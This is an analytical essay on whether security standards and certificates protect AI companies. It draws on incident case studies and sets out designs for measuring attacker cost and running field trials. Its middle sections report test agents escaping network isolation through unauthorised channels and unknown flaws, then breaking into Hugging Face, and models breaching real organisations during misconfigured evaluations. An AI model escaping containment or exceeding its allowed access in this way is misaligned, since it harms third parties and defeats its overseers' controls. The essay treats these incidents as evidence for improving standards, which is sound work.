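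This suggests that many victims had neglected measures that experts already recommended. That is mildly encouraging for standards, which can turn such advice into requirements. But the database contains only incidents, so it can't show whether companies that escaped attack had neglected the same measures as often. For attacks aimed directly at an AI model, Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control may help, but they found little research on what good practice would be.

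They also complain that published reports leave out crucial information about the company and its AI application. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a way to classify AI security incidents, notes that few databases cover them and that most rely on press articles instead of reports from the companies involved. A press article may not mention whether the victim held a certificate or which systems the certificate covered.

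### Target's certificate

Target, an American retailer, is a useful older comparison because its certification is on record. The company said it was certified in September 2013 as meeting PCI DSS, the payment-card security standard. That November and December, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. They entered the network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then installed malware on Target's tills.

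The standard covered part of what went wrong at Target. It required companies to monitor for intrusions and have staff available to respond to alerts. Target's monitoring software raised alerts, but staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in 2014 that the company appeared not to have responded to several of them, so it seems to have neglected this requirement. The standard also required companies to encrypt card numbers when storing them or sending them over public networks. It did not require encryption in a till's working memory, which might have helped because the malware copied the numbers from there.

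The assessor may still have done a proper job. In September he could have confirmed that the software worked and that staff were on duty, but he could not have known how they would react to a warning in November.

### When a breach counts as proof of non-compliance

Supporters of a standard can reply that a breached company can't have been compliant at the time, even if it was certified. Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said in 2009 that nobody had yet found a company that was complying with PCI DSS when it was breached. She may well have been right, since companies change after an audit.

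But investigators can nearly always find a violation if they look hard enough. Stevens and colleagues counted 851 controls in a later version of the standard. If a company kept each control working 99.9% of the time, and lapses were independent of one another, the chance that all of them worked on a given day would be

$$0.999^{851} \approx 0.43$$

On most days, a thorough investigator would find even this very disciplined company violating at least one control. If each control worked 99% of the time, the chance of finding no violations on a given day would be about 0.02%.

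If any violation is enough to excuse the standard, no theft can count against it, and the claim that compliant companies don't suffer breaches becomes as impossible to refute as the claims Herley criticised. The excuse also makes the certificate less valuable, because banks and customers can't see whether a company complies today and rely on a certificate that may be months old. If a company can stop complying within weeks of being certified, the scheme has a serious problem even if the standard itself is perfect.

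The reply is fair if an investigator names the unmet requirement and shows that meeting it would probably have stopped the attack. The ignored alerts at Target might pass this test, but an out-of-date visitors' log wouldn't. Someone evaluating a certification scheme can avoid the dispute by counting every company with a valid certificate as certified, even if investigators later find it at fault.

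### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran them as agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help with their test tasks.

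Controls failed at both companies. Many standards would call for the kind of controls OpenAI had. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company limited the test environment's network access and monitored the environment. The agents got around the limits through previously unknown flaws in a shared program that supplied them with software packages. An assessor who checked the limits beforehand would probably have passed them, but might have objected that many test runs used the same login for that program.

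The monitoring also partly worked. On 27 June it alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity test, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the shared program. They took the program offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through another flaw. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

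According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report is evidence that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

A company could do everything OpenAI did and still meet a requirement to monitor its systems and investigate alerts. A stricter standard could specify when a test must stop, for example whenever an agent uses a system in a way the test doesn't allow. That rule would probably have applied on 27 June, and an assessor could check in advance that the staff on duty had the authority to enforce it. EN 304 223 requires separate environments for development and model tuning, but an assessor would have to decide whether this requirement covers environments for dangerous tests.

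Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion into the company's systems to weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets, which let a malicious dataset run code on its machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since fixed the weaknesses, replaced the credentials and tightened the controls on its internal systems. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the response used to be slower at weekends.

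These repairs show what Hugging Face could improve, but not that it had violated any requirement. General security standards require restricted access and monitoring, but companies decide most of the details. It is unclear whether a certificate covered the affected systems at either company.

The evidence on the Hugging Face intrusion is unusually good because OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, published its own account. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Victims of ordinary criminals seldom get an account from the attacker, so their reports may be wrong about which control failed.

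### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that provided the test environments.

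These tests lacked the isolation that should have contained them, so the incidents are not evidence that isolation fails when it is in place. A simple requirement to try every connection before a test begins would probably have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic lists this check and live monitoring of the tests among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

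An assessor could check for an open connection in minutes by trying to load a website from inside the environment. Reading the records would be a much worse method, because a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

However, the assessor would have to examine the right company. A certificate for Anthropic might exclude environments that a partner runs. The partner's own certificate might cover its offices and customer data but not an exercise that supposedly contained only fictional companies. Anthropic says such exercises can appear low-risk because the companies in them are supposed to be fictional.

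The models broke into the organisations using basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and interfaces that didn't require a login. A scheme like Cyber Essentials, which has requirements on passwords and access, might have helped these victims more than any standard for AI. In a less ordinary case, a model published a malicious software package, and the malware scanner of one victim, a security company, installed it during routine checks. The package ran on 15 systems in the hour or so before the public registry removed it. Anthropic hasn't named the three organisations, so outsiders can't check whether any of them held a certificate.

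### LiteLLM, compromised twice

In March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a program that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Its maker also uses the name LiteLLM. According to TechInformed, the company's website said it was certified under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant reports on a company's controls, and a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period of time. Both schemes concern general security, so the case is a test of them rather than of an AI security standard.

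On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. These versions were designed to steal passwords and other credentials from the computers that installed them. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame three weaknesses in how the company built and released its software. All the steps ran in one shared environment, that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the company hadn't specified which version of an outside security scanner to use. A compromised version of the scanner ran in that environment and gave the attackers the publishing credentials.

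Both schemes covered these weaknesses in broad terms. ISO/IEC 27001 deals with suppliers and the protection of credentials, and TechInformed cites guidance that auditors can use SOC 2 to report poor vendor management. But neither scheme requires a company to pin every tool it uses to a specific version, so an assessor could reasonably have passed LiteLLM's arrangements. Nobody has published what the assessors found. A dispute over the compliance firm that reportedly handled the certification also makes their work harder to judge. The firm denies faking evidence.

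Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek recertification under both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, with independent auditors. By early September, LiteLLM had announced its new SOC 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. It called the recertification complete there but didn't mention ISO/IEC 27001, so the status of that certificate is unclear.

On 21 October attackers tampered with LiteLLM again. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), they used one engineer's account to change the release process and start a release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete records of what they had done. The approval step worked as designed, but it only required two accounts to agree, and the attackers controlled both.

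The company believes the attackers took the engineers' credentials from the logs of an internal system. It first suspected they had got into that system through a recently patched flaw. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) instead traces the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public code repository in May. Publishing a master key would violate any sensible requirement to protect credentials. The auditor might have had a chance to notice the exposed key, depending on which months the new SOC 2 report covered.

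A standard that requires logging can create a new weakness unless it also limits what the logs contain and who can read them. EN 304 223 requires operators to log user actions, and an operator might do that by recording a model's full responses. LiteLLM found that such responses sometimes contained engineers' credentials.

LiteLLM's customers could have avoided both malicious releases by waiting a day before installing new versions. In October the tampered software was available for less than three hours. In March it was available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), or about three hours according to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an NHS alert. Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar waiting period for the company's own tools. Security schemes usually encourage fast updates, but a one-day delay would fit within a 14-day patching deadline, and a standard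 could make an exception for urgent fixes.

### What the cases have in common

| Organisation | Certificate or claim of compliance | Did a standard cover the failure? | Was the requirement met? | Did a control fail anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | PCI DSS certificate from September | Partly: alerts, but not card data in a till's memory | Apparently not for alerts | Unclear |
| OpenAI's test environment | Unclear | Monitoring yes; isolation depends on whether test environments count | Largely, as far as the report shows | Yes: agents escaped the network limits |
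| Hugging Face | Unclear | In broad terms | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic and Irregular's test environment | Unclear | Depends on whether test environments count | No: the connection was open | No: the isolation was missing |
| The three organisations Anthropic's models reached | Unknown, as they are unnamed | Weak passwords yes; the scanner unclear | Apparently not for passwords | Unclear |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Claimed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | In broad terms | Unclear | Unclear |
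| LiteLLM, October 2026 | New SOC 2 Type 2 report; ISO/IEC 27001 unclear | In broad terms | Yes for approval of releases; apparently not for the published key | Yes: attackers controlled both accounts |

None of the AI companies is known to have complied with EN 304 223 at the time, so the incidents aren't evidence that the standard failed. They are more useful for identifying specific requirements that might help. Checking that a test environment is isolated, searching public code for keys and waiting before installing a new release take little effort, and an assessor could verify them. It is harder to write a requirement that would have stopped OpenAI's agents from finding unknown flaws, though a clear rule for stopping the tests might have limited the damage.

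In all three AI cases, the attackers relied mainly on ordinary weaknesses such as poorly protected credentials and software flaws. Nobody stole a model by collecting its answers or hijacked an assistant with a prompt injection. Together with Grosse and colleagues' findings, this suggests that general security standards matter a great deal for AI companies. But three incidents are a tiny sample, and they became public partly because they were dramatic. Copying a model might leave so few traces that its owner never notices.

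### Attacks and companies missing from the reports

When a control stops an attack, there is usually no incident to report. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and eventually broke into one company's application. Some of the other targets may have had good controls, and others may have had nothing of use to the model. An evaluator who knew which controls those targets had, and which targets the model seriously tried to break into, could learn far more than from the one victim.

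Case reports also leave out how many companies were at risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach, and 70 of the victims held a certificate. The certificate might seem useless, but the conclusion depends on how many companies held one:

| Certified companies | Breach rate, certified | Breach rate, uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 70 of 900 (8%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 500 of 1,000 | 70 of 500 (14%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |

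Even counting the breaches can be difficult. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked data stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM to 2,488 corporate domains. A database could record this as one incident at a supplier or as thousands of incidents at its customers, and that choice would greatly change a comparison of certified and uncertified companies.

Many incidents never become public. Anthropic's models first broke into an outside organisation in April, but Anthropic didn't discover this until it went looking in July. The two organisations it had contacted by the time it published its report hadn't noticed anything. Companies that notice an attack may prefer to keep quiet, especially if they hold a certificate that customers rely on. Mandatory reporting can't reveal attacks that nobody detects, but *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* predicts that databases will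 receive more first-hand reports once laws such as the EU's AI Act require them.

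## How to show that a standard raises the cost of attack

Incident reports leave out most failed attacks, so researchers have to plan a comparison in advance to learn whether a standard works. An experiment can show within weeks whether a standard's controls raise the cost of an attack. Finding out whether the standard reduces attacks on real companies takes longer and needs far more participants, because some companies won't install the controls and some attackers will switch to other targets.

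### Choosing what to measure

The obvious outcome for a field study is the number of successful attacks per organisation per year. Better monitoring can push this number up, and so can growth in the use of AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that incidents involving leading AI models roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of the models grew by about 350% a year. Over two years, the number of incidents per unit of use therefore changed by a factor of

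$$\frac{2^2}{4.5^2} \approx 0.20$$

By one estimate, AI incidents quadrupled while incidents per unit of use fell by 80%. The estimate covers misuse and harmful output generally, not just attacks, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. But an evaluator who chose between the two measures after seeing the results could report either a large rise or a large fall. A study should therefore name its main measure beforehand. For AI agents, it should probably also report attacks per million actions.

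A different problem with loss per organisation is that one attack can dominate the average. If 30 of 1,000 companies lose £20,000 each, the average loss is £600. If another of the 1,000 loses £20 million, the average rises to £20,600, and a comparison between two groups mostly shows which group that company was in. The evaluator could cap each loss at £1 million in the main analysis, which would reduce the average to £1,600, and describe the very large losses separately. Losses also depend on how well a company recovers, so good backups can reduce them without preventing any attacks.

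Attacker cost is the measure closest to what a control is supposed to change. Testers can measure it in expert hours, but they should also record computing bills, because an expert with a good AI tool may do in an afternoon what used to take a week. Counting attempts is easier but can be more misleading. At a tenth of a penny per email, 1,000 attempts cost £1, whereas ten attempts that each use up a £50 verified account cost £500.

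A bounty, the reward a company pays outsiders for reporting a way in, directly puts a price on an attack. If nobody claims a £20,000 bounty for a year, finding a way in may cost more than £20,000, or nobody competent may have looked. A company could start with a low offer and raise it until somebody claims it. But researchers who already know a way in may wait for a higher offer, and a criminal buyer might pay more than the company.

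### The same system with and without the controls

Researchers could test EN 304 223 on an AI assistant that reads a company's email and can make payments. They would build two copies, one with the standard's controls and one with only the controls the developer would have installed anyway. Both copies would hold fake data and fake money. An attack would succeed if it made the assistant pay £100 into an account the attacker chose.

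The researchers recruit 16 attackers with no ties to the developer, the standards body or the certifier. They sort them into eight pairs of similar skill, then toss a coin to decide who in each pair gets the protected copy. Nobody attacks both copies, because lessons from one would help with the other. All the attackers receive a full description of the defences they face, because past adaptive tests have shown that tests with uninformed attackers reveal little. Each attacker has up to 40 hours and the same computing budget, and wins a prize for succeeding.

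The results below are invented:

| Pair | Hours to success, unprotected copy | Hours to success, protected copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | No success in 40 |
| 4 | 6 | 31 |
| 5 | 8 | No success in 40 |
| 6 | 11 | No success in 40 |
| 7 | 15 | 38 |
| 8 | 24 | 20 |

Three attackers never got in. If the researchers left them out, the protected copy would seem to take 22.4 hours on average, compared with 9.25 for the unprotected one. This would discard the cases in which the controls worked best. Entering the failures as 40 hours raises the average to 29, which is still too low because those attackers needed more than 40. A better method divides all the hours spent by the number of successes:

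$$\text{Unprotected: } \frac{74}{8} = 9.25 \qquad \text{Protected: } \frac{232}{5} = 46.4$$

On this measure, the controls make a successful attack take five times as long. The calculation assumes that an attacker's chance of success in the next hour stays the same. The median times, which don't depend on that assumption, also differ about fivefold: 7 hours without the controls and 34.5 hours with them.

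At £100 an hour, the cost of a successful attack rises from £925 to £4,640. That would deter a thief who expects to make £2,000, but not one who expects £50,000.

Sixteen people is a small sample. In seven of the eight pairs, the attacker who faced the controls took longer. If the controls made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. A test that also ranks the differences by size gives a probability of 1.6%, because the one pair that went the other way had the smallest difference. The researchers should choose the test before they see the data.

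If all eight attackers had failed against the protected copy, they would have spent 320 hours without a success. Still assuming a constant chance of success per hour, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that a success takes at least 107 hours on average (320 divided by 3), but not that the copy is unbreakable.

Six months later, the researchers repeat the experiment with new attackers and the latest tools. Suppose a success now takes 6 hours on the unprotected copy and 20 on the protected one. The controls still multiply the time per success by 3.3, down from 5. Without retesting the unprotected copy, the researchers would see only the fall from 46.4 hours to 20 and couldn't tell how much of it came from attackers improving in general. The protected copy, left unchanged, shows how quickly the original controls lose their value. The researchers should also test a third copy that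 its developer has updated as the standard requires, to see whether the standard makes developers keep up.

EN 304 223 leaves most of the details to developers, so one protected copy represents only one reading of the standard. The researchers should therefore ask perhaps five engineering teams to each build a protected copy from the text, with the same budget. If an assessor would pass all five, but a successful attack takes 10 hours on one and 200 on another, a buyer learns very little from a certificate, even if the average is high. This may be the most useful experiment for a standards committee, because it would show which provisions are too vague.

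### How many companies a field trial needs

A field trial would randomly assign companies to adopt the standard or carry on as before. Lane recommends starting any evaluation with a feasibility study and warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive. A trial of a security standard would also need many companies, because few suffer a successful attack in any one year.

If $p_1$ is the share of companies attacked successfully in a year without the standard and $p_2$ is the share with it, the number of companies needed in each group is about

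$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that a useless standard would appear to make a difference in only one trial in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real fall of the stated size four times out of five. For a fall from 4% to 3%,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0384 + 0.0291)}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

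| What the trial has to detect | Companies per group |
|---|---|
| A fall from 4% to 2% in one year | 1,140 |
| A fall from 4% to 3% in one year | 5,300 |
| The same fall from 4% to 3%, with companies followed for three years | 1,830 |
| The same fall over one year, if 70% of one group and 10% of the other install the controls | 15,100 |

Following companies for longer helps because more of them suffer an attack. But this assumes that the controls work as well in the third year as in the first, which is doubtful where attackers adapt.

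The last row is the most realistic for a voluntary standard. Researchers can't force companies to comply, but they can offer free certification and technical help to a random half of those that apply. Some companies that get the offer will never finish the work, and some that don't will install the controls anyway, so the attack rates are 3.3% in the first group and 3.9% in the second. This smaller difference nearly triples the number of companies needed. Researchers can use the random offer as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of the controls themselves, but that doesn't reduce the number needed.

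Certification alone would cost about £26 million for 5,300 companies, based on the average of £4,941 that organisations spent to get Cyber Essentials. For comparison, Lane cites a US task force that recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a proposed AI research programme, or about 1% of the programme's six-year budget of $2.6 billion.

If attackers move to companies without the standard, a trial of this kind will exaggerate the benefit. Researchers can check for this by varying the share of companies that receive the offer. They might offer certification to 20% of companies in some industries and 80% in others, choosing the industries at random. If attacks on companies that didn't get the offer are more common in the 80% industries, attackers are probably moving. This design needs even more companies, because those in the same industry tend to resemble each other.

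### Comparisons without random assignment

When nobody can assign the standard at random, evaluators can use the comparison of changes that Lane recommends, known as difference-in-differences. Data from earlier years can make its assumption, that the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, more or less believable:

| Share attacked | Two years before | One year before | First year with the standard |
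|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 6.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Non-adopters | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Both groups improved by 0.5 points before the standard took effect. In its first year, the adopters improved by 1.5 points and the others by 0.5, so the estimated effect is a fall of one point. If the adopters had already been improving by 1.5 points a year, that estimate would reflect a trend that began before the standard.

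Matching trends can't rule out the effect of something else that happened to the adopters in the same year. Axon and colleagues cite a finding that in 2019 organisations bought an average of three new security products a year. If adopters buy more than other companies do, the comparison will attribute the effect of the extra products to the standard. The baseline year also adds random variation. If a company's attacks in one year barely predict its attacks in the next, detecting a fall from 4% to 3% takes about 11,300 companies per group, roughly twice as many as in a randomised trial.

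A threshold design suits a rule that applies only to companies above a certain size. If a law covered companies with at least 250 employees, those with 250 to 259 should be much like those with 240 to 249, apart from the law. A sudden drop in attacks at 250 would be good evidence that the law works for companies of about that size. Evaluators would need thousands of companies close to the threshold. They would also have to check that companies weren't staying at 249 employees to avoid the law.

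### New rules in Europe and Illinois

The EU's AI Act will provide one opportunity to test this. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk AI systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For the eight months between those dates, only the first group will have to meet the cybersecurity duty in Article 15.

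Eight months is a short time in which to detect a difference in attacks. If 4% of companies suffer an attack each year, about 2.7% will suffer one in eight months, and detecting a fall of a quarter, to 2%, would take about 8,000 companies in each group. Article 15 mainly binds the companies that supply high-risk systems, and there may not be 8,000 of them in each group. Makers of recruitment software also face different attackers from makers of medical devices. The original deadline for the first group was August 2026, so many suppliers may have done much of the work already, and an evaluator would need a baseline from before they started.

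Companies may interpret the duty differently. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both. Suppliers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues note that much of this information will go only to regulators. The regulators would therefore have to do the evaluation themselves or give researchers access.

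Illinois's audits of large AI developers, due from 2028, will cover far fewer companies. If there are a dozen of them and each has a 4% chance of a successful attack in a year, the chance that none of them suffers one is

$$0.96^{12} \approx 61\%$$

A year without attacks would therefore be the most likely result even if the audits had no effect. But a dozen developers release many models, and an auditor could measure how many hours it takes to break each one before and after the developer fixes the problems the audit found. Illinois could learn more from those tests than from counting breaches.

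### RAND's security levels

The standards described so far mostly list what a company must do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, instead defines five security levels by the attacker each one should stop. The levels are for protecting a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. Level 1 should stop amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000. Level 3 should stop a group like ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million. Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

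A developer could test its claim to have reached level 3 by hiring ten professionals, giving them $1 million and several months, and asking them to steal a file of dummy weights. Leading AI developers can easily afford this. If the team succeeded, the claim would be false, however many controls an assessor had ticked off. If the team failed, the claim would have passed a fair test, though a different ten professionals might have succeeded.

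Nobody can run the same test for level 5, because no developer can hire a state's intelligence service and give it years to break in. Testers could try parts of such an attack, such as bribing an employee or tampering with a hardware delivery, but the overall claim would still depend on judgement.

RAND published a list of 38 ways to attack model weights, along with recommended measures for each security level. The measures are based on expert interviews and known attacks. They are a reasonable starting point, but a developer with all the measures for level 3 might still fail to keep out a level 3 attacker. An assessor who checks only for the recommended measures is checking which controls are in place, without testing whether they would stop an attack.

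### AIUC-1 and its tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, uses insurance to connect its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, to outcomes. Companies that meet the standard can buy insurance for what their agents do. In Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared the idea to car crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather than carmakers.

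AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, explains how certification works. Outside auditors check the controls, and AIUC repeatedly tests the agent, then decides whether to issue the certificate. The requirements include common controls, such as limits on queries and on what an agent may do. The guidance also calls for testing the agent at least every three months with attacks, including prompt injections and jailbreaks, and setting a deadline for each repair.

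Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They say it is the only one of the four that requires an agent to reach set scores in tests. They liken this to measuring a car's stopping distance instead of checking whether it has brakes. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. These are advantages over a requirement that any dated test report can satisfy. Several of the report's writers, including the lead author, disclose that they work for AIUC.

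The value of a score depends on the test behind it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get insurance backed by AIUC-1. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If all 5,000 failed and were independent, the success rate for attacks of that kind would almost certainly be below 0.06%. An attacker who designed a new attack around the agent's defences could still succeed much more often. A buyer would need to know how many of the simulated attacks worked and whether the testers changed their methods after each failure.

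The other problem is who runs the tests. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The customer chooses the auditor and the agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

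AIUC's founders reply that lenient certificates would cost them money through losses on the agents AIUC had certified. This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid the claims, but according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by a company in the same field, AIUC instead earns commission from a partner insurer, some of it contingent. Contingent commission usually depends on how profitable the policies are. If AIUC's does, a bad year would reduce its income but wouldn't leave it with the losses, so it has an incentive to be strict, but a weaker one than an insurer has.

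AIUC warns that reliance on a few certifiers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of agents pass the same tests, one attack that the tests omit could work on many of them. Independent attackers should therefore retest a random sample of certified agents, using methods that AIUC didn't choose.

### What insurance data can show

AIUC and its co-authors have published the requirements, the reasoning behind them and evidence from other industries. To show that certification reduces attacks, they would need to compare insurance claims from certified agents with those from similar uncertified agents that have the same cover. Few such claims exist so far. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI. An insurer may record a loss caused by a hijacked agent as ordinary professional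 negligence and never learn that AI was involved.

Trout and colleagues find encouraging evidence in cyber-insurance. An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its premiums that it pays out in claims and related costs. In recent years, the best quarter of large American cyber-insurers had loss ratios that were on average 29% lower than the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers reduced the number and size of claims by choosing customers carefully, requiring controls and giving security advice.

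Loss ratios are a poor measure of this because they also depend on prices and on which customers an insurer accepts. An insurer that charges £1 million and pays out £300,000 has a ratio of 30%, but if it charged the same customers £500,000, the ratio would be 60%. Choosing safer customers lowers the ratio without making anyone safer. Grouping insurers by loss ratio and then comparing the groups' ratios can also produce a gap by chance alone. Among 20 insurers with identical customers, luck would put five in the bottom quarter each year, and a few enormous claims would widen the gap. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers did well every year and their customers suffered fewer attacks than similar companies insured elsewhere.

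The older successes in the report mainly concern accidents. After American insurers began pooling claims against anaesthetists and using them to develop safer practices, deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The pooled claims probably helped, but this before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from other improvements in medicine. Security has the added difficulty that criminals, unlike faulty oxygen supplies, may switch methods once a standard blocks the old one. Insurers could still use pooled claims to see which controls had failed, provided they updated the data quickly.

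### Rare incidents, private data and withheld protection

Breaches are too rare to measure in a small trial, but researchers could hire testers to attack companies' AI assistants and count how often they succeed. If testers who spend up to 40 hours on each assistant can hijack 40% of those without the standard and 30% of those with it, the same formula gives about 350 companies per group. At £100 an hour, testing all 700 assistants would cost at most £2.8 million, a fraction of the cost of certifying 5,300 companies. Real criminals may prefer easier routes, so researchers would also have to check whether assistants that did badly in the tests later suffered more real attacks.

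Companies have good reasons to keep incidents private, and even basic information about their defences can be hard to get. Axon and colleagues warn that data collected directly from organisations may be incomplete. A trial can require companies to report in return for the free certification, and offer the comparison group payment or later certification for doing the same. A statistics office could hold the records and publish only totals.

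Competition is the main obstacle to insurers sharing data. Trout and colleagues say that American law lets insurers pool claims data, but each insurer hopes its own data will give it an advantage in pricing. Trout and colleagues expect this advantage to fade quickly with AI, because old data soon stops being useful. They also accept that goodwill won't be enough. Insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging information, and developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation. Developers will probably report these only if the law requires it. Regulators could start by asking insurers how many AI policies they sell and what they pay out, as American regulators already do for cyber-insurance.

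In the trial described here, the comparison group can do whatever it likes, including adopt the standard at its own expense. This weakens the ethical objection that a trial leaves half of the companies unprotected, which would be serious if researchers told companies to remove their controls or put off buying new ones. No one yet knows whether the standard protects companies better than whatever else they would spend the money on. If assessors can handle only 1,000 companies a year, most applicants have to wait anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served.

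The objection is much stronger for a control that clearly works, such as fixing a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. Researchers should give such controls to everyone and use the trial for controls whose value is in doubt. They should also decide in advance how large a difference between the groups would make them stop the trial early and offer the standard to everyone.
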